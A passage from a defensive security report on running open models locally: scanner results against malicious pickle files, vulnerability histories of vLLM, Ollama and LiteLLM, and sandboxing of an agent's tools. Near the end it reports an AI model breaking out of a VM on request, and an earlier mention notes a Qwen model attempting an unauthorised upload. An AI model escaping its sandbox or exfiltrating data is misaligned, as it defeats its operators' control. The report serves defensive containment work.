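| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 96 of 254 (38%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 of 252 (20%) | 0 of 84 (0%) | Ali and Case |
| ModelShield | Observation | 0 of 252 (0%) | 37 of 84 (44%) | Ali and Case |
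| RE-MOAT | Observation | 0 of 254 (0%) | 21 of 80 (26%) | Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 |

The two results for Fickling are nearly opposite. Ali and Case report that it could not read PyTorch's archive format, which would explain the misses. Digregorio and colleagues used an older version and probably tested a different part of it, a check that runs during loading, as a restricted loader does. Qin and colleagues tested it on other files and found that it flagged 99.6% of the harmless ones. An organisation considering Fickling should try it on its own files first.

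PickleScan's 6% false-alarm rate also depends on the sample. In Qin and colleagues' test, it wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless files it could scan (177 of 697). Many of the false alarms come from functions like `getattr`, which reads a named part of an object. Attackers can misuse it, but popular image-recognition models also need it to load, and a scanner that checks only function names can't distinguish the two uses.

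The 37 misses make ModelShield look worse than it is. In 16 of those files, the hidden code only printed a message, and in others it crashed or needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Digregorio and colleagues go further and argue that the 21 files their program missed weren't malicious, because they could not harm the machine. That is reasonable for counting attacks, but an auditor should still reject a file that prints "hacked" when it loads, because someone has added code that doesn't belong there.

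Neither program raised a false alarm in this test, though each was tested by its own developers. Running a file to observe its behavior doesn't guarantee so few false alarms. Ali and Case also tested DynaHug, an earlier program that watches system calls, and it flagged every file in the set. Observing a file as it runs is also slower. ModelShield takes 12.3 seconds for a typical model and PickleScan takes less than a tenth of a second, but the difference hardly matters to a company that checks a few models a month.

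### Results against files made to evade detection

Scanners do much worse when an attacker tries to get past them. Ali and Case collected 29 disguised attacks that other researchers had published. ModelScan detected 9 of them (31%), PickleScan 14 (48%), Fickling 18 (62%) and a newer scanner called ModelAudit 19 (66%). ModelShield detected all 29, because the disguises changed how the file delivered the attack but not what the attack did to the machine.

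Other tests gave similar results. In their 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded attacks to Hugging Face, with permission, based on the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. The flaws had been public for several weeks, and the researchers did not try to hide the attacks. Hugging Face labelled three of them "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth. Qin and colleagues tried ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven published evasive files, and none of the tools could scan any of the files.

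*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that its most successful attack had an evasion rate of 63% across ten scanners. The attack also got past PyTorch's weights-only mode, so the zero in the table for that mode does not guarantee that it is safe. Restricted loaders are still a much better default than unrestricted loading, but they are not enough protection on their own against an untrusted pickle file.

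ModelShield's perfect score is also limited, because the 29 attacks were designed to fool programs that read files. An attacker who expects observation can write code that stays inactive during the test. Digregorio and colleagues say that RE-MOAT has no protection against this. They knew of no malicious model that used this technique, but that could change if hubs start to rely on observation.

### Why most alarms are false

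Malicious models are so rare that even an excellent scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a site's 100,000 files are malicious, and its scanner catches all of them but also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless files. The scanner would raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

In general, if a fraction *p* of files is malicious and a perfect detector wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

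*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, this gives 0.091. The studies above found rates closer to 1 in 3,500, which would mean about 35 false alarms for each true one, or over 200 at PickleScan's 6% false-alarm rate.

Real scans also produce many false alarms. When Ali and Case ran their four comparison scanners on 10,000 models, 565 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only eight of those were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each true one. Ohayon and colleagues reported that about 98% of "unsafe" flags on Hugging Face were wrong. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found all of them harmless. People who see so many false alarms will tend to ignore real warnings too.

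Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they make sense for loading a neural network. This lets it distinguish a normal use of `getattr` from an attack. On the researchers' own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1 file in 1,000 were malicious, it would still raise about seven false alarms for each true one.

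False alarms are a bigger problem for Hugging Face than for the software company. If the company downloads a dozen pickle files a year, it should expect one to three false alarms at PickleScan's measured error rates. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether each alarm is real, because she can usually download a safetensors version of the same model instead, with almost no extra effort.

### What a clean scan establishes

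A clean result means that the scanner found nothing on its list in the parts of the file it could read, and sometimes it can't read any of the file. Hugging Face labelled Digregorio and colleagues' two Skops attacks "Safe" because no scanner on the site supported the format. One scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site combined these results into the "Safe" label. Before relying on a label, the engineer should check that the scanner supports her file's format.

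Even for supported formats, a clean scan may only about halve the chance that a model is malicious. PickleScan missed 18 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, or 44%. If 1 model in 3,500 is malicious and PickleScan misses the same share elsewhere, a clean scan lowers the chance to roughly 1 in 8,000. The scan is even less useful against a determined attacker, who can download PickleScan for free and test a file against it before uploading.

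These scanners look for code that attacks the machine. They don't check whether someone has added instructions to the chat template, or whether the model has learned to write insecure code. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on repositories with custom code. The scanners reported nothing in the scripts that run during loading, but they mainly examine saved model files and largely don't cover custom scripts.

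For her Qwen copy, the choice of files protects her more than any scan. If she takes the weights in safetensors format, leaves out every pickle file, keeps `trust_remote_code` off and uses Alibaba's own chat template, very little in the package could run code. If she needs a model that exists only as pickle files, she can load it once in a sandbox with no network access, save the weights as safetensors and use only the new file.

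## Vulnerability reports on the software that runs models

The software company's engineer has chosen safetensors weights and Alibaba's own chat template, so very little in her download can run code. But the engine that loads the model, the gateway in front of it and the updater that replaces old versions are ordinary programs with bugs. Most of what outsiders know about these bugs comes from vulnerability reports. A researcher finds a flaw, tells the developer privately, and publishes it once a fix is out or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. Most published flaws also receive a CVE identifier and a severity score from 0 to 10.

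Each vulnerability report describes one flaw in detail, including what an attacker would need and what they could gain. Even many reports together don't show how often attackers use such flaws.

### One unsafe pattern in several engines

A large model often runs as several processes that send each other messages, sometimes across machines. Many engines send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it, so a hostile message can run code just as a hostile pickle file can. If the connection is open to the network and doesn't authenticate senders, anyone who can reach it can take over the server.

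Meta's framework for running Llama models had this flaw, CVE-2024-50050, until Meta patched it in October 2024. In 2025, the security news site The Hacker News reported that the security firm Oligo had then found the same pattern, which it named ShadowMQ, in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the code directly. SGLang's developers credited vLLM as the source in a comment in the vulnerable file, and Modular's developers borrowed the same logic from both projects.

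NVIDIA released a fix in TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2, and Modular also fixed the flaw. vLLM's developers left the old code unchanged but made a newer version of the engine's core the default, so an operator who switches back may still be exposed. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve had none. The Hacker News gave no CVE identifiers for either, so a tool that checks software against the CVE list might not have warned their users.

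An attacker who got in could steal the model, install software that mines cryptocurrency, or move on to other machines in the cluster. The engineer's safetensors files wouldn't protect her, because the dangerous pickle data would arrive over the network, not in the model download. Switching engines might not help either, since the next one may contain the same code. When she hears of a flaw in one engine, she should check whether hers shares the affected code.

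### A flaw that depends on the model

CVE-2026-22778 let an attacker take over some vLLM servers by sending a link to a malicious video. The attack combined two bugs. First, vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed the memory address of some of the program's data. Operating systems randomize these addresses so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which ones to target. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the flaw's official record, the leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The second bug was in the OpenCV and FFmpeg libraries, which vLLM uses to decode video. A malformed JPEG2000 image could make them overwrite memory, and with the leaked address the attacker could use this to run commands.

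GitHub's advisory *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2 February 2026) warns that a secret key didn't prevent the attack, which could go through an address that vLLM's key doesn't protect. The flaw was present from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* put vLLM's downloads at over 3 million a month.

That title overstates the danger, because many of those servers weren't vulnerable. According to a note in GitLab's advisory database, the flaw doesn't affect servers without a video model. If the software company's Qwen model handles only text, the engineer can install the fix at her next regular update. She has to check, though, since some Qwen models do accept video.

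The fix was also incomplete, because vLLM's developers added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages but did not apply it everywhere. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an advisory from 13 July, describes a leak that remained in the part of vLLM that imitates Anthropic's interface. The leak has a severity score of only 5.3, because a leaked address is of little use without another bug. But a company that installed 0.14.1 in February would have needed another update five months later.

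### Missing checks in a gateway

A gateway controls who can use the engine, so a flaw in the gateway can undo that protection. On 13 October 2026, the security firm Check Point disclosed two flaws in LiteLLM, a popular gateway that organisations use to send requests to various models. LiteLLM often stores these organisations' API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to paid services such as OpenAI's.

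In CVE-2026-35029, LiteLLM failed to check a user's permissions. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that somebody with a read-only account could access administrator functions, read files on the server, replace an administrator's password and make LiteLLM download and run code. In CVE-2026-59823, any user could make LiteLLM send its requests to a server of their choice, which would receive the API keys. Both flaws required an account, so the most likely attackers were insiders and people with a stolen password. Version 1.83.9 fixed both.

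The software company runs its own model, so its gateway may not hold any outside keys. An organisation that uses the same gateway for local and hosted models could also expose its keys to the hosted ones. Check Point's advice, as listed by Infosecurity Magazine, includes deleting unused accounts and confirming that limits on user roles are enforced. The engineer can test those limits by logging in with a read-only account and trying to change a setting.

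Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 100,000 LiteLLM downloads a month and ITPro reports 97 million, so neither figure is much use for estimating how many organisations were exposed.

### Ollama's unlabelled fix

Ollama's developers fixed CVE-2026-7482 within weeks, but most users had no way to know that the update mattered. Like the GGUF bugs of 2024, the flaw came from using a length stated in the file without checking it. If the stated length was too high when Ollama converted an uploaded file to another precision, it read past the end of the weights and copied whatever came next in memory into the new model file. An attacker could then use Ollama's upload function to send that file to an outside server.

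*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security firm that found the flaw, reports that the firm's researchers recovered other users' prompts, the standing instructions given to other models, and environment variables this way. If a coding agent had been using the server, the outputs of its tools, including source code, could also have been in memory. The attack caused no crash or error that might have alerted the owner.

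An attacker needed only network access to the Ollama server, which requires no password. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were reachable from the internet, and wrote that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), however, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, though many operators change the setting to share a server.

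Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1, released on 24 February, according to *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026), an article by the co-founder of the security firm Mondoo. Platform One, a US Defense Department software programme, reproduces the release notes in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*. They list support for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, lower memory use, web search and a new way to turn off automatic update downloads, but no security fix.

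Two days later, Cyera warned Ollama that users would not realise they had to hurry. Ollama's maintainers had asked Cyera to obtain the CVE identifier itself. Cyera applied on 2 March to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list, and still had no identifier on 26 April. It then asked Echo, a company authorised to assign one. The public record appeared on 4 May, 69 days after the fixed version.

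This delay matters because patching teams use vulnerability scanners to find out what to patch. A scanner lists the programs on each machine with their versions and looks them up in a database of known flaws, most of which comes from the CVE list. Until May, the database had no entry for this flaw, so a scanner would not have flagged Ollama 0.17.0 for it. A team that read the release notes would have seen only new features and could reasonably have put off the update. According to Echo's account in @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026), many teams did so.

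Programs that suggest updates automatically also don't recognise a security fix until a CVE record appears. One project's page on GitHub (2026) shows that Renovate, an update program, proposed Ollama 0.17.1 as a security update on 8 May, after the CVE record appeared. The project was still using version 0.3.6. The Defense Department programme was also far behind. Its page shows a proposed update from 0.12.11, which has the flaw, straight to 0.24.0.

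Attackers can learn of a vulnerability before it reaches the CVE list by reading changes to public source code. Ollama's fix was public and had a title about ensuring that the size of the weights is valid, so anyone following the changes could have seen what Ollama had previously failed to check. The unlabelled fix gave a head start to anyone willing to read code, which most defenders don't have time to do.

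CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw nearly identical to the one Cyera reported. The researcher Jeremy Brown found this flaw, CVE-2026-5757, with the help of AI. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did. When it published its notice on 22 April, it had been unable to reach the developers and wrote that no patch was available. The descriptions are so similar that version 0.17.1 may already have fixed this flaw, but neither Ollama nor CERT/CC has confirmed it. If it did, the fix had already been out for eight weeks, but readers of the notice would have thought there was nothing to install. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757*, the flaw's official record, lists only version 0.13.5 as affected and doesn't show whether other versions are.

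### When the update does the harm

The updater in Ollama's Windows version had two flaws. It downloads new versions in the background and installs them without asking, and it should check the developer's digital signature before each installation. In CVE-2026-42248, the updater called the function for this check, but on Windows the function always reported success. In CVE-2026-42249, the updater used unchecked text from the server's reply to decide where to save the download. A malicious reply could therefore place a program in the folder of programs that Windows starts at every login.

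Together, the flaws let an attacker run any program with the user's rights at every login, without a warning. But the attacker first had to control the reply that the updater received. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* describes three ways to do this: breaking into Ollama's update servers, using existing access to the user's computer, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. Hartmann thinks that hotel or conference Wi-Fi would be enough. This seems too pessimistic for the normal, encrypted update connection, since controlling the Wi-Fi doesn't by itself give an attacker a certificate that the computer will accept.

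The security firm Striga discovered the flaws while auditing Ollama's code and reported them on 27 January 2026, according to The Hacker News. Striga got no reply from the project's security address, and a maintainer acknowledged the report once, then stopped responding. After five weeks, Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, took over. It published both flaws on 29 April, when there was still no fix, and confirmed them in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5, warning that it had not tested others (CERT Polska, 2026). Striga found the same flaws in the code of later releases, up to 0.22.0.

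Ollama's developers added a fix to the source code on 11 May and released it in version 0.23.3, whose release notes describe it as "harden update flows". On 12 August, the entry in the OSV vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), still gave 0.17.5 as the last affected version. Hartmann considers every version up to 0.23.2 vulnerable, which adds 23 releases. A scanner that relied on the OSV entry would not have flagged those releases.

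Ollama's developers have been slow to respond to other reports too. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that could make the system stop working. The initiative, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published the flaw without a fix more than 13 months after reporting it to the developers.

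| Flaw in Ollama | Reported to developers | Fix | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak, CVE-2026-7482 | 2 February 2026 | Released 24 February 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| Similar leak, CVE-2026-5757 | 9 February 2026 | Unconfirmed | 22 April 2026 |
| Windows updater, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249 | 27 January 2026 | Added to the code 11 May 2026 | 29 April 2026 |
| Denial of service when downloading | 28 May 2025 | None at publication | 8 July 2026 |

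Striga advised users to turn off automatic downloads while the updater was unsafe. Ollama had added a setting for this in version 0.17.1, which also quietly fixed the memory leak. But users who turn off automatic updates have to notice for themselves when a new version matters, and Ollama's release notes were little help. According to the notes for 0.17.4, Ollama would not update automatically from 0.17.1, so people on that version had to download Ollama again.

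A secure updater can still deliver a malicious program if an attacker takes over the project's account. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. Attackers obtained its publishing credentials and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. The added code collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. PyPI removed both versions within hours.

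A company whose servers automatically installed the newest LiteLLM on the day of the malicious release could have lost its passwords, while a company pinned to an older version was safe. Checking the file against PyPI's hash would not have helped, and a scanner would have found nothing because no CVE record existed yet. An engineer who installs only package versions and hashes she has already reviewed won't pull in a new malicious release automatically, but she has to update deliberately to get real fixes.

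### Faults that ordinary audits can find

These flaws are mistakes that programmers have made for decades and know how to prevent, and they have little to do with artificial intelligence. The engines didn't check who sent a message or whether a size written in a file was correct, the gateway didn't check permissions, and the updater didn't check a signature. A senior manager at the security company Black Duck, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, called the LiteLLM flaws "familiar application security failures".

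Ordinary methods can also find these vulnerabilities. Oligo looked for a known unsafe function in one engine after another. Striga read Ollama's code, then confirmed that later releases had the updater flaws by searching each release for four telltale pieces of code. But the engineer would learn nothing about the engine's memory handling or the gateway's permissions from her Qwen model, however many questions she asked it.

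She can't audit all this software alone, though. Ollama's developers released 28 versions between 24 February and 7 May 2026, one every two to three days, and Ollama is only one of these programs. She could reasonably audit the company's own additions, such as the scripts that connect the agent to its tools, and check a few risky settings in the rest. For the engine and gateway, she depends largely on other people's reports.

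### Where researchers look

Those reports are a biased sample. Researchers tend to choose popular programs and look for mistakes they already know. Once Oligo had seen the flaw in Meta's framework, it could search other programs for the same function, so this kind of bug became well documented. An unpopular engine may have no CVE records because nobody has examined it. A lack of records would therefore be a bad reason for the engineer to replace Ollama with an obscure program, although Ollama's slow handling of reports is a fair reason for concern.

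Many of the people who publish flaws also sell protection against them. Cyera ends its advisory by describing its own products, though it admits that they don't yet cover Ollama. The flaw is real, since Ollama's developers fixed it and Echo independently confirmed the fix, but Cyera's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with estimates of how many companies are in danger. AI will also make it easier to search for flaws, as in Brown's case, so the number of reports could rise quickly even if the software is getting safer.

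The reports contain very little evidence about real attacks. The official records for the vLLM flaw and Ollama's memory leak both include an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. But CISA made each assessment within a day of the record's publication, and there is no sign that it checked again. A victim of the memory leak might also never notice it. Of the cases here, only the malicious LiteLLM releases were actual attacks, and the rest show what an attacker could have done.

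### Keeping a software inventory

To tell quickly whether a report applies to her company's software, the engineer needs an inventory, a list of the software the company runs, with exact versions and important settings. It should cover the engine, the gateway, the libraries they depend on, the GPU driver and the container software. Libraries matter because half of the vLLM flaw was in code that vLLM's developers had not written. The inventory should also include developers' laptops, because somebody may have installed Ollama on one without telling anyone.

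She would need to know how each machine is set up as well as which versions it runs. For the vLLM flaw, she would check whether the model accepts video, and for Ollama's memory leak, whether other machines can reach the server. For the updater flaws, she would look for Windows computers with automatic downloads turned on. If she kept these details in one place, she could deal with most of the reports above in a few minutes instead of searching every machine each time.

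The inventory should also keep old entries. When the record for the memory leak appeared in May, many companies urgently needed to know whether they had been running a vulnerable version in the preceding months. Echo advises anyone whose server was publicly reachable to assume that data may have leaked, replace the passwords and keys it held, and check the logs. Without a record of past versions, a company that updated in April couldn't tell whether this advice applied to it.

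A scanner that checks an inventory can find only the flaws in its database, so it misses any that nobody has published. The engineer can partly compensate by following the projects' own security pages and treating any change to how an engine reads files or network requests as a possible security fix. Some settings also protect her before she hears of a flaw. MITRE's record for the memory leak suggests accepting connections only from trusted machines, requiring a password for uploads, and restricting the server's outgoing traffic. A company that had applied these settings in January would have been largely protected during the 69 days when its scanner couldn't report the flaw.

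## Isolating a locally run model

Even after these checks, the software company's engine probably has undiscovered bugs, and nobody can fully predict the model's behaviour. Rescorla says the current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For the company, this means using four separate environments for jobs that people often put on one machine, and giving each environment only the connections its job requires.

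| Environment | Job | Connections it may open | What to keep out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine machine | Downloads and scans packages | Hugging Face and similar sites | Company data and passwords |
| Internal mirror | Stores approved versions | None | Files nobody has reviewed |
| Inference host | Runs the engine | The mirror and the log server | Source code repositories and passwords |
| Tool environment | Runs the agent's commands | The gateway and a short list of other addresses | Real passwords and unrelated repositories |

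The aim is that no environment combines strangers' files, valuable secrets and an open connection to the internet.

### The quarantine machine and the mirror

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises organisations to inspect a new model in a "secure development zone" before running it in their normal environment. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published this guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries.

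For the software company, that zone can be a spare computer on its own section of the network. It can reach Hugging Face but none of the company's internal systems. If a model requires a login, the engineer uses a read-only access key. She downloads the package under an account without administrator rights, checks the hashes, scans the files and reads the chat template. If she has to open a pickle file, she disconnects the machine from the network first. After each review, she restores the machine from a clean copy so that a malicious package can't interfere with the next one.

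She then copies the approved files to the mirror, a file server from which the company's other machines install their software. Only her approval account can write to it, and the other machines have read-only access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies, including the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommend a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. The mirror can also serve as this registry if the engineer records each version's hash and review date. She should keep a second copy of the hashes elsewhere.

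The mirror should also hold the engine's container image (the file from which a container starts) and Python packages, so that no server installs a new release, such as LiteLLM's malicious ones, before she has reviewed it. It should keep the previous approved version of everything so that the company can restore it quickly if an update fails.

The NSA advises having two people control access to the weights, which is difficult for a company with one security engineer. The advice is partly meant to prevent theft, which hardly matters for weights that anyone can download, unless the company has trained them further on its own code. Tampering is the bigger danger, and having a developer confirm each change to the mirror would provide most of the benefit of two-person control.

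### The inference host

The engine should run under a dedicated account without administrator rights. Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate privileges, and a container may start with several that an engine never needs. The engineer removes every privilege, adds back any the engine turns out to need, and turns on the setting that stops a program from gaining new ones. She also keeps the container software's control interface out of the container, because access to it usually gives full control of the host.

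The engine can read the weights but not change them. Otherwise, an intruder who briefly took over the engine could alter the weights, and the changes would remain after a restart. The rest of the container's files can be read-only too, apart from a temporary folder and the cache. Some files in vLLM's cache can run code, so the engineer gives the cache a folder that only the engine's account can write to, and empties it whenever she installs a new version.

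The host has no route to the internet. Its firewall lets the engine read from the mirror and send logs, and blocks every other outgoing connection. The engineer also puts the model-loading library in offline mode, so that a missing file produces an error instead of a download attempt. If the engine runs across both of the company's servers, the messages between them should travel on a private network that no other machine can join, because Oligo found flaws in how engines handle such messages.

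The engine accepts connections only from the gateway, which requires a separate login for each person or program and encrypts their connections. This protects the addresses that vLLM's own key does not cover.

A company that rents servers from a large cloud service has one more address to block, the metadata address. A program on a rented machine can use it to look up details about that machine, often including temporary passwords for the company's cloud account. An engine rarely needs this address, and a tool environment almost never does. The software company's own two servers don't have one, but any cloud machine it rents for the agent's tools probably would.

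Logs should record requests, answers, tool calls and blocked connections. The engine sends them to another machine, where its account can add entries but not change or delete them, so an intruder can't erase the evidence. The NSA also recommends storing log data so that it can't be changed. These logs will contain source code and whatever else developers paste into the agent, so the company has to protect them as carefully as its repositories.

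### The environment for tools

The agent's tools run commands that a model has written, possibly after reading a stranger's web page, so they need the strictest limits. For each job, the company starts a fresh environment with a copy of the one repository the job concerns. The agent works from an unprivileged account, with limits on memory, disk space and running time. When it finishes, it submits its changes for a developer to review, and the company deletes the environment. A developer's laptop is a poor place for this work because their home folder often contains keys to other systems.

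By default, the environment can't open any network connection. The engineer adds an egress allowlist of the few addresses the agent needs, such as the gateway and the internal mirror. A proxy, a program that passes on network requests, enforces the list from outside the environment, where the agent can't change it. This allowlist would have stopped the upload that the Qwen model attempted in Cohere's test, whatever the reason for it.

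A list of permitted sites gives only coarse control, since a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agent-written code, notes that common sandboxing tools can't distinguish between kinds of web request. With finer rules, the company could let the agent download from a package site but not upload to it. It could also give each tool its own list, so that a code formatter, for example, has no network access.

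Passwords are harder to isolate because the agent needs some of them for its work. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes how an agent can use a password without seeing it. The environment holds only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to an approved address, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real password, but only in one specified part of the request. If the placeholder or the password appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the password from replies. A misled agent therefore has no real password to leak, but it can still misuse the access while the job is running, so the password should work for only one repository and expire within hours.

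### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A sandbox's strength depends largely on how much it shares with the host. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

Programs in ordinary containers make system calls directly to the host's kernel, so one serious kernel bug can expose the host and every other container on it. gVisor puts a second, simplified kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so the container can reach less of the host's kernel.

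A virtual machine (VM) has its own complete kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates its hardware, such as a disk and a network card. To escape, an attacker would generally have to take over the VM's kernel and then exploit a flaw in the monitor, the host's support for VMs or the processor. The monitor for a full VM emulates many devices, and each one adds code that may have bugs. Firecracker, a monitor for lightweight VMs, emulates only a few. Kata Containers starts each container inside its own lightweight VM.

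| Technology | Shared with the host | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | Very little |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel | 2–5 ms per new connection and 20–40% slower file reading in one deployment |
| Lightweight VM | The processor, VM support in the kernel and a small monitor | Starts in a few hundred milliseconds |
| Full VM | The processor, VM support in the kernel and a large monitor | Slower start and more memory |

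The gVisor figures come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare organisation. It considers the slowdown acceptable because each answer from the model already takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. But those agents mostly sent requests to a hosted model. A coding agent that compiles a large program reads thousands of files and would be slowed more. *Sandlock* also warns that gVisor can cause compatibility problems with build tools.

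*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the host's kernel still handles some system calls. Kata is slower than an ordinary container. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a lightweight VM for coding agents on Apple computers. It accepts that VMs isolate better than containers but cautions against ranking every isolation method this way. Some operating systems enforce detailed rules on what a program may do, and whether those rules protect better than a VM depends on the expected attacker.

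Lightweight VMs have worked well in practice. Amazon's cloud and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker to run customers' code. *Sandlock* objects to using a VM for each command because the start-up time seems long beside a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. The software company can avoid most of this delay by starting one VM per job and running all the job's commands in it.

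*ClawLess* (2026) notes that the VM boundary that protects the host also prevents an agent from doing tasks that involve the host. For example, an agent inside a sealed VM can't organise the files on someone's laptop. This limitation matters less for a coding agent, which can work on a copy of the repository.

A VM may not contain the most capable models. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, repeatedly broke out of an ordinary full VM but not out of Firecracker in the same test. The test ran on one researcher's machine, and he had asked the model to escape. The software company's Qwen model is weaker and hasn't been told to escape. But Rescorla puts the best Chinese models about six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, so the company could be downloading a model with similar skills in 2027.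 Trail of Bits recommends fast updates to the host, minimal permissions, active monitoring and a fresh environment for each use. These measures are inexpensive if the company already creates its tool environments automatically.

### Why GPUs weaken isolation

A container normally cannot use the host's GPUs. It usually gets access through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of programs on the host that connects containers to the GPU driver. The toolkit has high privileges while it sets up a container, so a bug in it can give the container control of the host. Researchers have found several such bugs.

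| Flaw | Published | Severity | Last affected version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the first flaw and reported it to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. NVIDIA released a fix within four weeks, but it was incomplete, and a related flaw with a severity of 8.3 followed. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz also disclosed the second flaw in the table and considered it very easy to exploit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the severity of the newest flaw, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives the version that fixes it.

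To exploit CVE-2024-0132, an attacker had to control a container image that the victim ran. A cloud service that runs its customers' images on shared machines was in serious danger, since one customer could reach the others' data. The software company would have been at risk only if it had run an image from an untrustworthy source. Wiz points out that the attack doesn't require the host to be reachable from the internet, so a firewall would not have helped. The company's best protection is to accept images only from its own mirror. Trend Micro, another security firm, gives similar advice and also recommends restricting access to the container software's controls and turning off unused optional toolkit features.

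Wiz estimated that the first flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments and the second 37%. These figures measure how common the toolkit is, not in how many places an attacker could supply an image, and Wiz sells products that find such problems. Still, Wiz is right that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between a valuable system and untrusted code, and that designers should add a stronger one, such as a VM.

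GPUs make that advice harder to follow. gVisor can support them, but it forwards many requests to the host's driver, so code in the sandbox can still reach flaws in that driver. Firecracker supports few devices and has traditionally left out GPUs. A full VM or Kata can take over an entire graphics card and load its own driver, so a driver bug endangers the VM before the host. But then no other VM can use the card, which is a drawback for a company with two servers.

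The company can avoid most of this problem by keeping untrusted code away from the GPU. The engine needs the GPU but runs only software that the engineer has approved, so she can run it in a hardened container on the GPU server. The tools run unpredictable commands but rarely need a GPU to edit files or test ordinary programs, so she can run them in lightweight VMs on a different machine.

### What official guidance asks for

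The NSA's guidance covers most of the settings above, including firewalls with allowlists, encrypted connections, strong authentication and logs of inputs and outputs. It recommends running models in "hardened containers or virtual machines" but doesn't explain when a container is enough. It also advises hiring outside experts to test a system before it goes into use.

The newer Australian guidance, last updated in March 2026, covers hardware in more detail. It warns that the drivers and built-in software of AI chips give attackers additional targets, so it recommends accepting only signed drivers, checking at start-up that nobody has altered the system, and managing the machines through a separate network. Both documents are checklists for large organisations, and a small company would still have to work out its own firewall rules.

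More detailed instructions may come from NIST, the American standards institute. It is preparing "overlays", which select and adapt security controls from its general catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. NIST (2026) planned five reports. The third would cover organisations that adapt and use generative AI. In January it had only an annotated outline of the second, on predictive AI. NIST has since renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems", and still describes the overlays as future work.

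In 2026, the NSA and its Australian counterpart released a separate document on agents, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". According to Security On Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*, it covers the risks agents inherit from language models and those that come from their greater complexity, with particular attention to critical infrastructure.

### What internet scans show

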